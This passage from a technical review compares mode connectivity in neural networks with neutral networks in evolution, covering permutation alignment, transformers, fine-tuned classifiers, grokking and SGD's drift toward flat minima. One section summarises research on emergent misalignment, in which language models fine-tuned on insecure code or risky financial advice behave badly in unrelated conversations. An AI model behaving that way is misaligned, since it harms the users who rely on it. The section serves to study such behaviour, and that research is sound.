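Besides narrow networks, Ainsworth and colleagues list failures for networks early in training, VGG networks on handwritten digits, networks trained with unsuitable step sizes, and the ConvNeXt architecture, which has unusually few permutation symmetries. They also construct two good solutions for a tiny network with only four possible reorderings, none of which makes the loss flat along the line between them. The conjecture covers only solutions that SGD finds, so this example doesn't refute it, but it shows that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee linear connections.

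Experiments cannot refute the conjecture for networks of realistic width either, because nobody can try all 10^3498 arrangements. Flat loss along the line after reordering proves that a suitable arrangement exists, but a remaining barrier may only mean that the method missed it. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that permutations alone do not explain linear connectivity, since narrow networks train in much the same way as wide ones but do not become linearly connected.

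### Transformers

Modern language models are transformers, which have more symmetries than the networks above. Each layer contains neurons and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. All layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. One can reorder the neurons and the heads, and also rotate the whole residual stream if every layer's weights rotate to match.

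Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, aligned all three. They first matched the weights of two separately trained models, then adjusted the reorderings and the rotation to lower the loss of mixtures near the midpoint, without changing either model's function. The barrier between small vision transformers trained to classify images fell from 1.69 to 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.46 to 0.00 on CIFAR-100. When they replaced the rotation with a reordering, barriers of 0.45 and 0.53 remained, so their method could not remove the barriers with reorderings alone.

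Barriers were harder to remove in language models. Between two six-layer models in the style of GPT-2, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41, so perplexity was still about 1.5 times as high in the middle of the path as at the ends. All the zero barriers Theus and colleagues found were for vision transformers, although they describe their results as low and zero barriers for vision transformers and GPT-2.

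Attention heads have further symmetries that this method did not use. The product of a head's query and key weight matrices determines which earlier words it attends to. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by a matching inverse leaves the product unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this symmetry depends on how the model represents word order. It holds if the model adds position information to its input, as the original transformer did.

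Many recent models instead use rotary encoding, which inserts a rotation between the two matrices. The rotation depends on how far apart the words are, so a change to the matrices preserves the head's function only if it commutes with all of these rotations. For a head of size 64, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues report that linear connectivity in transformers depends strongly on the position encoding.

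Li and Shen (*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, 2026) applied alignment to published models with up to 7 billion weights. They also used symmetries inside the heads, and transformed both models rather than one. The table shows their results beside those of Theus and colleagues.

| Models and test data | Source | Linear barrier before | After alignment |
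|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2 style, books | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Large vision transformer, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights, Wikipedia text | Li and Shen | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights, Wikipedia text | Li and Shen | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights, Wikipedia text | Li and Shen | 8.10 | 1.53 |

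The two OLMo models have a perplexity of about 11 each. The worst mixture of the two has a perplexity of 52 with alignment and about 36,000 without it. Li and Shen take the difference between Pythia and OLMo as a sign that factors other than size matter, and suggest training data, initial weights and the course of training. For the large vision transformers, accuracy was 86% and 83% at the ends of the aligned line and never fell below 69% between them.

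Li and Shen prove that transforming one model can achieve anything that transforming both can. Transforming both still lowered the barrier for the 160-million-weight Pythia from 0.27 to 0.18, so the gain came entirely from an easier search. A better search might lower the other barriers too.

The low barriers on Wikipedia text are less impressive than they look, because Li and Shen adjusted the transformations on training text from the same collection they used for testing. The endpoints compute fixed functions, so only the mixtures could adapt to that collection. This may help explain why the perplexity for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia falls from 13.2 at one end to 9.7 a tenth of the way along, before rising to 15.7 in the middle. The barrier is only 0.18 because it is measured from the endpoints, whereas the loss rises by 0.48 from the dip to the middle.

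On other tasks, the mixtures were much worse than the originals. For the 410-million-weight Pythia, accuracy on science questions was 81.5% for the original, 60.0% for the aligned mixture and 31.5% for the unaligned one. On questions about everyday physical reasoning, it was 66.4%, 55.7% and 55.4%, so alignment barely helped. Li and Shen acknowledge that low barriers on Wikipedia text do not mean that other abilities survive, and suggest that training the transformations for longer might help.

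Test error can also dip near the ends of the line when nobody has tuned the mixtures. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths and aligned them in pairs by weight matching. At 16 times the standard width, mixing a tenth of one network into the other raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, and accuracy then fell toward the midpoint. There was no gain without alignment, or when they moved a network the same distance in a random direction. The effect is tiny, but it shows that accuracy is not quite constant along the line between aligned networks.

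An alignment connects one network to a rearranged copy of the other. If the rearrangement is a rotation, one can often undo it gradually without changing the function, which gives a path from the copy back to the original. One cannot swap two neurons gradually in this way, so a line of flat loss to a reordered copy doesn't show whether a low-loss path leads to the original arrangement.

### Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint

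Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Two versions that start from the same pretrained checkpoint inherit the same neurons in the same positions, so they usually need no alignment. The copying experiment is the closest controlled equivalent, with the checkpoint corresponding to step k. Practical results are consistent with this. Kiss and colleagues describe model soups, which average the weights of several models fine-tuned with different settings from a common starting point, and which improve accuracy and robustness. Ainsworth and colleagues report that the method achieved state-of-the-art results on ImageNet.

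This may work because fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than training from scratch, so D in the estimate cD²/8 is small. The curvature also changes little over a short distance. If the loss in that region is shaped like a bowl, no point on the straight line between two models has a higher loss than the worse of them.

The copies in Frankle and colleagues' experiment trained on the same data as the network they came from, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the data and often the objective. Some evidence suggests that a difference in data alone need not create a barrier. Frankle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter, in which small networks with the same starting weights trained on separate parts of a set of handwritten digits and ended up linearly connected. But those networks had the same task. When two models are fine-tuned for different tasks,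 the linear barrier has to be measured separately for each task's loss, and one loss can stay flat along the line between the models while the other does not.

Fine-tuned models can also fail the test on a single task. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, showed that models fine-tuned from a common starting point are not always linearly connected, and related the barriers to differences in how the models generalise. The toy network suggests one way this could happen. Pretraining may settle every choice that matters for predicting text but leave the network near (0, 0) for a choice that only the new task requires. Noise in fine-tuning could then send one copy to (1, 1) and another to (−1, −1). Longer training or larger steps could also increase D, although the full-length runs of Frankle and colleagues show that long training does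 not always create a barrier.

Reinforcement learning in post-training usually trains a language model on its own outputs. Unlike in the copying experiment, two copies that begin to behave differently therefore also begin to train on different data, and any early difference between them could grow. Straight low-loss paths between image classifiers are only indirect evidence about models trained this way.

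## Networks with equal loss that compute differently

Every network on a low-loss path does well on the data used to compute the loss. Two networks can do equally well on those data through different mechanisms and then behave differently on other data. Connectivity matters for models that look alike in training only if low-loss paths also join networks with different mechanisms.

For example, suppose the toy network with two hidden neurons has to recognise cows, and every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. Let a be 1 if the animal is cow-shaped, and b be 1 if there is grass. The first neuron's only input is a and the second's is b, so the output is v₁w₁a + v₂w₂b. In the training photographs a and b are both 1 and the right output is 1, so the loss is (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ − 1)², as before.

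The setting (1, 1; 0, 0) uses the shape and (0, 0; 1, 1) uses the grass. Both have zero loss, as does every point on the curved path between them, where v₁ = w₁ = cos φ and v₂ = w₂ = sin φ. For a photograph of a cow on a beach, however, a is 1 and b is 0, so the output along the path is cos²φ. This falls from 1 to 0, so the loss on this photograph rises from 0 to 1.

### Text classifiers that follow different rules

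In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues looked for such differences among 248 text classifiers, all fine-tuned from the pretrained language model BERT. Classifiers for the same task differed only in the random order of the training examples and, for two of the three tasks, in the random starting weights of the last layer.

The MNLI task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the QQP task whether two questions mean the same thing, and the CoLA task whether a sentence is grammatical. Each task also had a diagnostic data set. The MNLI set contained pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", which share their main words although the second does not follow from the first. The QQP set contained questions with reordered words, and the CoLA set contained sentences from linguistics papers that were not used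 for the training data.

For each task, Juneja and colleagues computed the loss on ordinary test data at 11 points on the straight line between every two classifiers, and used an algorithm to sort the classifiers into two groups according to how much the loss rose. On MNLI, the loss stayed low between classifiers that did badly on the diagnostic set, and between those that did better, but barriers separated the two kinds. The paper plots these barriers but doesn't list their heights. The table gives the average scores of the larger and the smaller group (accuracy for MNLI and, for the other tasks, two measures on which 1 is perfect).

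| Task | Classifiers | Ordinary test data: larger / smaller group | Diagnostic data: larger / smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 88 and 12 | 84.4% / 83.9% | 30.1% / 9.6% |
| QQP | 100 in all | 0.879 / 0.872 | 0.436 / 0.424 |
| CoLA | 47 and 1 | 0.601 / 0.600 | 0.537 / 0.576 |

MNLI is the clearest case. The 12 classifiers in the smaller group treat a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, while the larger group uses sentence structure. The larger group does better, but still gets most of the diagnostic pairs wrong.

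The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. On QQP the groups differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic data. Relative to the spread within the larger group, they differ more on ordinary data than on diagnostic data, so they may differ in general quality more than in the rule they follow. On CoLA the second group is a single classifier, which did better than the rest on the diagnostic data.

The measure that Juneja and colleagues used to form the groups is also stricter than the linear barrier. It is the most that the loss rises, on any stretch of the line, above the straight interpolation between the ends of that stretch. If the loss goes from 1.0 down to 0.6, up to 0.9, down to 0.6 and back to 1.0, their measure is 0.3 although the linear barrier is zero.

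Differences in neuron order probably do not explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied Git Re-Basin's matching methods, the best match they found left every neuron in its place. More training did not generally remove the groups. On QQP, classifiers near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger group, but those well inside either group moved further into it.

The groups largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the last layer alone before training the whole network. This first step is a convex problem, so every run should reach about the same solution before the other layers start to change. The result fits the suggestion in the previous section that pretraining can leave more than one solution open, and that noise early in fine-tuning then determines which one a run reaches.

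Juneja and colleagues used the method of Garipov and colleagues to join a classifier from each MNLI group by a curved path on which the loss on ordinary data was nearly constant. The loss on the diagnostic pairs peaked along this path, so the path passed through networks with poor rules.

### Networks that use or ignore a cue

Juneja and colleagues compared classifiers that happened to learn different rules, whereas Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, created the difference deliberately. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 photograph, in a position that indicated the class. Networks tend to learn the simplest useful feature, so a network trained on these images relied on the box, while one trained on the original photographs ignored it. Both networks did well on images with the box in the correct position, but only the second did well when the box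 was missing or in a random position.

"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" defines two networks as mechanistically similar if the same set of changes to the input leaves their loss unchanged. Because this definition is based on behaviour, two networks with different internal computations can count as similar, and the result depends on which changes are tested.

Accuracy fell along the straight line between the box-using and the box-ignoring network, even after the neurons were reordered to match their responses. The smooth curve of Garipov and colleagues joined the two networks without a drop in accuracy on the kind of data used to find it, but accuracy changed along the same curve on images with altered boxes. Lubana and colleagues found this pattern in two architectures and on three data sets, including one that paired each photograph with a picture of clothing that gave away the class.

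They also argue that such paths should exist in general. They rely on an earlier theorem by Simsek's group, which states that all perfect solutions form one connected set if every layer has at least one more neuron than the task needs. The proof does not depend on which features a solution uses. But the theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and the example by Kuditipudi and colleagues shows that spare neurons do not guarantee that solutions are connected in every network.

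The linear barrier followed the mechanism more closely. Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without boxes. With small or medium steps, the network usually stayed linearly connected to the original on boxed images and kept using the box. With large steps, a barrier appeared and the network stopped using the box. If every original training image had a correct box, a barrier appeared even with small steps, because the network had learned nothing else that could help on the new images.

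Lubana and colleagues then raised the barrier deliberately. They began with a network trained on photographs, 60% of which had boxes, and fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without boxes. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 75.7% without a box but only 23.6% with a randomly placed one. They then added a penalty that pushed the loss on boxed images toward 1 at points along the line back to the original network. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 68.8%, while accuracy without one was 73.4%.

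This is better evidence for a link than a correlation across existing networks, because Lubana and colleagues changed the barrier itself. But a barrier does not determine which new mechanism training produces. On the images paired with clothing, the same penalty produced a network that was 74.2% accurate without the clothing and only 40.4% accurate with the right clothing, so the cue now misled it. The researchers needed a second penalty to get networks that mostly ignored the cue.

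### Which way the inference runs

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a linear barrier remains between two networks after accounting for symmetries, the networks use different mechanisms. They claim in their abstract to demonstrate this, but their theorem proves a restricted form of the converse, that networks relying on features of different complexity cannot be linearly connected. Even the full converse would not establish the conjecture, because some barriers could have causes other than a difference in mechanism.

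The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that all have the same positive output weight. Suppose the loss is zero everywhere on the line between two such networks. The output for each training example must then be constant along the line. Each neuron's contribution to that output is linear along the line, except for a possible upward bend where the neuron switches on or off. Upward bends cannot cancel one another, so the sum can be constant only if no neuron switches. The two networks must therefore have the same neurons active on the same examples.

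Lubana and colleagues argue that this is impossible, under any reordering of the neurons, when one network uses a feature that can be read with a single threshold and the other uses a feature that needs several. The argument does not directly apply to ordinary networks because their output weights have both signs, so upward and downward bends can cancel.

Both directions of the inference held in experiments on networks of this type with 512 hidden neurons. Networks trained on data with both a simple and a complex feature used only the simple one. They had low-loss lines to networks trained on the simple feature alone, but barriers to networks trained on the complex feature. Two networks trained on the complex feature were linearly connected once their neurons were in matching order.

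Neither direction holds in general. If we remove the hidden neurons in the cow example, so that the output is w₁a + w₂b, the shape solution is (1, 0), the grass solution is (0, 1), and the training loss is zero on the whole line between them. With the hidden neurons, the linear barrier between networks that compute the same two functions is 0.25. The barrier therefore depends on both the function and how the network represents it.

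Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this kind of exception but doubt that it matters in practice, because SGD tends to learn all features of equal complexity rather than just one. In the example, training from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), which uses both features. But their argument concerns only which solutions training finds, and different training data could still lead two networks to different features.

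A barrier can also exist without any difference in mechanism. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the smallest toy network compute the same function and have a linear barrier of 1. Lubana and colleagues exclude such cases by allowing for symmetries, but they expected only reorderings of neurons to matter for networks trained with SGD. The vision transformers of Theus and colleagues are a counterexample, since the barriers that remained after reordering vanished once rotations were also allowed. Someone who tried only reorderings could have mistaken those barriers for a difference in mechanism.

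Juneja and colleagues found a different kind of counterexample with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining. Classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa had barriers about as large as those among the BERT classifiers, but did not form clear groups. A linear barrier between two fine-tuned models is therefore a good reason to test them on other data, but not a substitute for doing so.

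### Low loss on one data set and not on another

A network that memorises its training data and one that has learned the underlying rule can also have equal training loss but different mechanisms. Sometimes a single training run produces both in turn. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to do well on other examples only much later. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, explain this by comparing two regions of weight space, one where training loss is low and one where held-out loss is low. A memorising network is in the first region but not the second, and grokking occurs when training reaches the overlap late.

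A small transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 97 from half of the 9,409 possible sums. It answered all the training sums correctly after about 1,000 epochs. The training loss then fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 before accuracy on the held-out sums approached 99%. SGD had therefore followed a path from a network that memorised the training sums to one that had learned addition. The training loss kept falling along this path, apart from some spikes, so the two kinds of network were connected on the training data. The loss on the held-out sums was high for most of the path.

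Tian and colleagues changed the overlap by changing only which sums they held out. Because x + y equals y + x, a random split usually puts the reverses of many held-out sums in the training half. When they kept each sum and its reverse in the same half, with the same number of training examples, the network did not learn the held-out sums in any of ten runs. When they kept only 60% of the pairs together, it again learned the held-out sums late in training.

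Tian and colleagues also searched directly for networks with low loss on the training half and high loss on the held-out half. Each step combined the direction that lowers the training loss with the direction that raises the held-out loss. On a related task, raising one number below 97 to the power of another, the search found networks with nearly perfect training accuracy and almost no correct answers on the held-out examples. With much larger sets of numbers, it found fewer such networks but also fit the training examples less well, so they do not treat this result as a clean measurement of the overlap.

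Attributing grokking to the mismatch between regions explains less than it seems to, because the two regions differ by definition if a network can have low training loss and high held-out loss. The experiment with reversed sums is more informative. It shows that whether training reaches the overlap can depend on which examples are used, not only on how many.

In this task, the overlap seems to be connected. Tian and colleagues trained ten pairs of networks separately and joined each pair by a path on which the loss over all 9,409 sums, training and held-out together, stayed below 0.0015. They treat this as evidence for a single connected region, not as proof. In general, though, a region that is connected on the training data need not stay connected when low loss on other data is also required, as the cow example shows. The settings (1, 1; 0, 0) and (−1, −1; 0, 0) both use the shape and classify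 the cow on the beach correctly. The curved path, with φ going from 0 to 180 degrees, joins them at zero training loss by switching to the grass and back. But the loss on the beach photograph depends only on v₁w₁, and as in the toy network with one neuron, v₁ cannot change sign without that loss reaching 1. The barrier is therefore zero on the training photographs and 1 on the beach photograph.

### Language models fine-tuned to behave well and badly

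The most relevant test would compare language models that differ in whether they behave well. Betley's group reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on safe code for the same requests did not show this effect. Nobody seems to have measured the barrier between the well-behaved and misaligned versions of a model, though three papers address closely related questions.

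*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a language model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. In most cases, the lower the loss on that advice, the more misaligned the model's answers to general questions. Changing the training schedule had little effect, and it is unclear from the paper whether the runs ended in the same minimum or in different misaligned minima. Measuring the loss along the lines between the finished models' weights would help to decide this.

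The appendix of *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) plots the landscape around a model along the direction that fine-tuning on insecure code moves it, and describes that direction as harmful only to safety. This would fit the pattern in the image classifiers, where the loss on some data stays low while behaviour on other data changes, but a plot along one direction does not show the barrier between two models.

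Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, studied how easily models move between misaligned and aligned behaviour by repeatedly fine-tuning them toward one and then the other. Earlier work had found that a little training restored good behaviour, which might suggest that the misaligned state is less stable. This rapid recovery largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length in the training data. Abrupt changes in the weights that others had linked to misalignment also did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

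Measuring a loss barrier between the secure and insecure models would not settle the main question, because they learned different answers to the same requests, so neither has low loss on the other's training data. A more informative experiment would take two language models that earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere, and measure the loss along the path between them on both the training data and the data where their behavior differs. The closest experiments so far use image and text classifiers.

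## How the evolutionary and the neural-network pictures match and differ

Where such experiments are missing, results from evolution may help, because its theory of connected landscapes is older and some small landscapes are completely known. Both literatures find that good states in high-dimensional spaces are often connected, but for different reasons. A result about genotypes therefore applies to neural networks only if the reason for it also holds for them.

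### Where the connections come from

In the random landscape, viable genotypes form a network because each has more than one viable neighbour on average. A neural network's weights vary continuously, so a weight setting has no discrete set of neighbours. The loss also changes continuously, so every setting close enough to a good one is nearly as good, and a mode cannot be isolated in the way a viable genotype is when all its neighbours are lethal. For neural networks, the question is how far the low-loss region around a mode extends.

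According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021), each training example that a single-output network must fit exactly removes one dimension from the set of solutions, provided the examples impose independent conditions. A network with a million weights and 50,000 examples then has a zero-loss set of 950,000 dimensions. But this count describes the set only locally, and the paper notes that the set may have many separate components. For example, the toy network with loss (vw − 1)² has two weights and one example, so its solutions form a one-dimensional set, which is in two pieces. In the random landscape, the local count of viable neighbours is enough to guarantee a giant component, because viability is independent across genotypes. The number of free directions in a neural network gives no such guarantee.

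Low-loss paths must exist because solutions form long, thin sets, and not because reordering the hidden neurons gives so many copies of each solution that their low-loss regions overlap. The model of continuous traits by Gravner and colleagues allows a rough test of the overlap explanation. Suppose each copy sits at the centre of a low-loss cube of side 2r, in a space where every weight ranges from 0 to 1, and the copies are scattered at random. With m copies and n weights, a giant component requires m(4r)^n > 1. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons that takes images of 784 pixels as input has about 930,000 weights and 10^3498 reordered copies of each solution. So 4r must exceed 10^(−3498/930,000), or about 0.99, and each cube would have to span half the range of every weight. No trained network would keep a low loss if all its weights changed by that much at once.

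The two fields match better in how connection fails. An RNA shape with m base pairs has about 2^m separate neutral networks, and the solutions of the linear networks that Zhao and colleagues studied form 2^(l−1) separate pieces for l layers. In both cases a property with two values cannot change gradually without ruining the result. In RNA this property is the orientation of a base pair, and in the linear networks it is the sign of a determinant. Longer RNA sequences do not remove the split, but two simultaneous mutations can. Wider layers do not remove it in the linear networks, but a spare neuron can.

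The theory of the giant component also covers most viable genotypes, whether or not evolution visits them, while the mode connectivity experiments cover only networks that training found. Draxler and colleagues connected ten networks of each architecture. If only 74% of training runs ended in one connected region, ten runs would still all end there about one time in twenty. The experiments are therefore good evidence about typical outcomes of training, weak evidence about rare ones, and hardly any evidence about low-loss parameter settings that training does not reach.

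### Percolation applied to images

At least one group has used percolation theory to explain mode connectivity, though for a network's inputs and not its weights. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025) keep the network fixed and vary the image. Between two photographs that a network confidently puts in the same class, the loss usually rises along the straight line. By adjusting the image with the highest loss on that line, they got a path of two straight pieces with very low loss. They also connected two artificial images for an untrained network, using a path of four pieces.

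One explanation for why images with the same label are connected divides the space of images into small cubes and labels each cube by the network's output. If each cube independently has a given label with probability p, the cubes with that label form a giant connected component once p exceeds roughly one over the number of neighbours. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so each cube has 6,144 neighbours, two in each dimension, and p needs to exceed only about 0.00016.

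Vrabel and colleagues call this a conjecture because nearby images give similar outputs, so the labels are not independent. They expect this similarity to make connection easier, but evolutionary work by Gravner's group gives a reason for doubt, since it found that similarity between neighbours can also raise the threshold. Here the biological result is relevant to neural networks because both arguments start from the same mathematical model. The argument is harder to extend from inputs to weights. Vrabel and colleagues suggest that mode connectivity in general comes from high-dimensional geometry, but the calculation with reordered copies shows that a model of randomly placed solutions can fit weight space badly.

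### Same function or same loss

The function a neural network computes corresponds to a phenotype, and its loss corresponds to fitness. A neutral network in biology therefore corresponds to a connected set of weights that all compute the same function, such as one branch of the curve vw = 1. Along most low-loss paths the network's predictions change, so these paths are more like the bands in a holey landscape, which contain many phenotypes of similar fitness. Gavrilets disregards the fitness differences within a band, much as mode connectivity researchers disregard small rises in loss. An accessible path corresponds to a path along which the loss never rises, which is a stricter condition than those for a band or a low-loss path.

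Genotypes with equal fitness in one environment can differ in ways that matter in another, just as networks with equal loss on one data set can behave differently on other data. Hayden's ribozymes accumulated mutations that made no difference until the environment changed, and the cow classifiers perform equally well until they are shown a cow on a beach. This part of the analogy requires no assumption about the shape of either landscape, because connected states with equal scores can differ in anything the score doesn't measure.

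### Hybrids and the straight line

The closest biological analogue of the straight line between two networks is a hybrid. Two populations can diverge along a path of fully fit genotypes and still have inviable offspring, just as two networks can have a high linear barrier and a low-loss curve between them. A hybrid that takes each gene from only one parent is not an average of the two, but Gavrilets points out that his model also describes organisms with two copies of each gene. In these organisms, the offspring of two genetically uniform populations have one copy from each population at every locus, which is the closest biological equivalent of the line's midpoint.

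Reordering a network's neurons also has a counterpart in evolution. Suppose a gene exists in two copies at different loci, and one population loses the first copy while another loses the second. Both populations are healthy, but in a species with a single set of genes, a quarter of the hybrids would inherit no working copy. The toy network's solutions (1, 1; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 1, 1) also fail to mix because they use different neurons to do the same job.

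Time apart has different effects in the two cases, though. In Gavrilets's model, isolated populations drift apart until their hybrids fail. The network copies that Frankle and colleagues made after a small amount of shared training stayed linearly connected through another full training run. These experiments did not find the barriers growing with separate training that one would expect by analogy with reproductive isolation.

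### How a population spreads over a neutral network

A population moving among equally fit genotypes does not visit them all equally. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, worked out where it settles. A small network from *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate* (2012) illustrates the idea. It has three loci, and genotypes 000, 100, 010 and 001 have fitness 1 while the other four are lethal. Genotype 000 has three neutral neighbours and the other three viable genotypes have one each, so the average over viable genotypes is 1.5.

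Let P_s be the share of the surviving population with genotype s. Mutation is equally likely in every direction, so each genotype receives individuals from its neighbours on the network in proportion to their shares. When the shares have stopped changing,

λP_s = sum of P_t over the neutral neighbours t of s,

with the same λ for every genotype. Adding up these equations counts each P_t once for every neutral neighbour of t, so λ is the average number of neutral neighbours that an individual in the population has. It is also the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair.

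In the example, let x be the share of 000 and y the share of each other genotype. Then λx = 3y and λy = x, so λ² = 3 and λ ≈ 1.73. About 37% of the population has genotype 000 and 21% has each of the others. Genotype 000 is more common, though no fitter than its neighbours, because all its mutants survive while two thirds of the mutants of the other three die. As a result, the population is more robust to mutation than an average genotype on its network.

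If the four genotypes form a square instead, each has two neutral neighbours, so λ is 2, the same as the network's average. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) proves that the population's robustness always exceeds the network's average if genotypes differ in robustness, mutation is equally likely in both directions, and genotypes off the network have zero fitness. For example, a network in which one genotype has 100 neutral neighbours, and those have no other neutral neighbours, gives λ = 10, although its average is just under 2. According to *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, the gain in robustness over the average on random networks is considerable when they are sparse and negligible when they are dense.

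All this requires a population that produces many mutants in each generation. If mutations are so rare that each spreads or vanishes before the next occurs, the whole population shares one genotype at a time. A lethal mutation then leaves that genotype unchanged, and over time the population visits every genotype equally often, so the average in the example is 1.5 again. Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested both cases on a neutral network of 51,028 RNA sequences of 18 bases. The average sequence had 12.0 neutral neighbours and the largest eigenvalue was 15.7. The average in simulated populations approached 15.7 when population size times mutation rate was above 500, and stayed near 12.0 when it was below 1. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, a 2007 paper, applied the theory to a protein and inferred an eigenvalue above the average, which means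 some of the protein's genotypes have more neutral neighbours than others.

### How SGD moves along a zero-loss set

SGD also tends toward states that tolerate small changes, but by a different route. Take the toy network with loss (vw − 1)², and add a random error ε of +½ or −½ to the right answer at each step. With r = 2η(1 + ε − vw), a step changes v to v + rw and w to w + rv. Multiplying out gives

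new v² − new w² = (v² − w²)(1 − r²).

Whatever the sign of the error, the difference between v² and w² shrinks. Starting from (2, ½), the weights therefore move slowly along the curve vw = 1 toward (1, 1), the flattest point on that branch. The trace of the Hessian (the sum of the second derivatives of the noise-free loss with respect to each weight) is 2(v² + w²) on the curve, so it falls from 8.5 to 4. With η = 0.01, r is about 0.01 in size and the difference halves in roughly 7,000 steps. With half the step size, halving the difference takes four times as many steps.

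Li and colleagues prove more generally that, with random errors in the labels and a small step size η, SGD moves along the zero-loss set in the direction that lowers the trace of the Hessian, and that the movement becomes substantial after about 1/η² steps. Without label errors, r is zero once vw = 1, and the toy network stops. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) shows the effect in a real image classifier. Training on random labels and then on the true ones produced a network with zero training loss but only 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would have stayed there, because both the gradient and its noise vanish. With random label errors, SGD escaped and came within 1% of the accuracy of normal training.

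Later work suggests that SGD does not always prefer flat solutions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, find that SGD repeatedly leaves sharp regions for flatter ones early in training, then becomes confined to one basin, and that stronger noise delays this confinement. But *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model in which label errors are larger in some directions than in others, and there SGD can move toward arbitrarily sharp solutions even though much flatter ones exist. In this model, SGD reduces the fluctuation of the gradient, which only sometimes coincides with curvature. Most language models are trained with optimizers from the Adam family, which reduce a different measure of sharpness, according to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025). That paper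 describes the theory of Adam's preferences as still incomplete.

Flatness resembles mutational robustness because in both cases nearby states are also good. However, a population gains robustness only when it contains many competing genotypes, whereas SGD moves a single weight setting. A lethal mutation also leaves no trace in the survivors, but when a step takes the weights off the zero-loss set, SGD pulls them back to a slightly different place.

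A more important difference is that mutation can alter any gene, whether or not it affects fitness. The noise in SGD comes from errors on training examples, so near a perfect solution it pushes the weights only in directions that change the output on those examples. One example is the cow classifier with two hidden neurons, on the curved path where v₁ = w₁ = cos φ and v₂ = w₂ = sin φ. At each step, label noise multiplies all four weights by the same number, 1 + r, so φ never changes. A network that recognises cows by shape would therefore never come to use the grass, even though the path has no barrier and the trace of the Hessian is 4 everywhere on it. A population on such a neutral path would wander along it, because mutation can also change φ.

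Real training is less tidy, because networks seldom fit their data perfectly and training examples conflict. Even so, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports related work showing that SGD's noise slows movement along flat directions, while undirected noise does not. Rates of neutral drift in evolution therefore don't indicate how quickly a network changes its mechanism.

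### Obstacles without a drop

A stuck population can escape by crossing a fitness valley or by drifting over its neutral network until some member is one mutation away from a fitter genotype. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, call the obstacle on the second route an entropy barrier. Selection does not oppose this drift, but exits may be so rare that the population has to search a large part of the network to find one.

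They compare the two waiting times. Let the population's genotype be σ times as fit as those in the valley, and suppose that crossing takes w mutations. A lineage in the valley dies out after about 1/ln σ generations, so the chance that it acquires any particular mutation first is about μ/ln σ, where μ is the mutation rate per locus. It needs w − 1 of them. In a population of size M, the waiting time is roughly proportional to

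(1/(w!Mμ)) (ln σ/μ)^(w−1),

where w! counts the orders in which the mutations can occur. Searching a neutral network of V genotypes, each with ν neutral neighbours on average, takes about V/(Mνμ) generations. The two times are equal when

V = (ν/w!) (ln σ/μ)^(w−1).

Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield give an example with ν = 60, a mutation rate of one in a million, and a valley 1% below the population's fitness. If the valley is three mutations wide, the population can search about a billion neutral genotypes in the time it takes to cross it. By the same formula, the number is 300,000 for a width of two and 2.5 trillion for a width of four. If the population is 10% fitter than the valley instead of 1%, the number for a width of three rises only about 90-fold. Populations therefore tend to leave by a neutral path if there is one, and otherwise where the valley is narrowest rather than shallowest.

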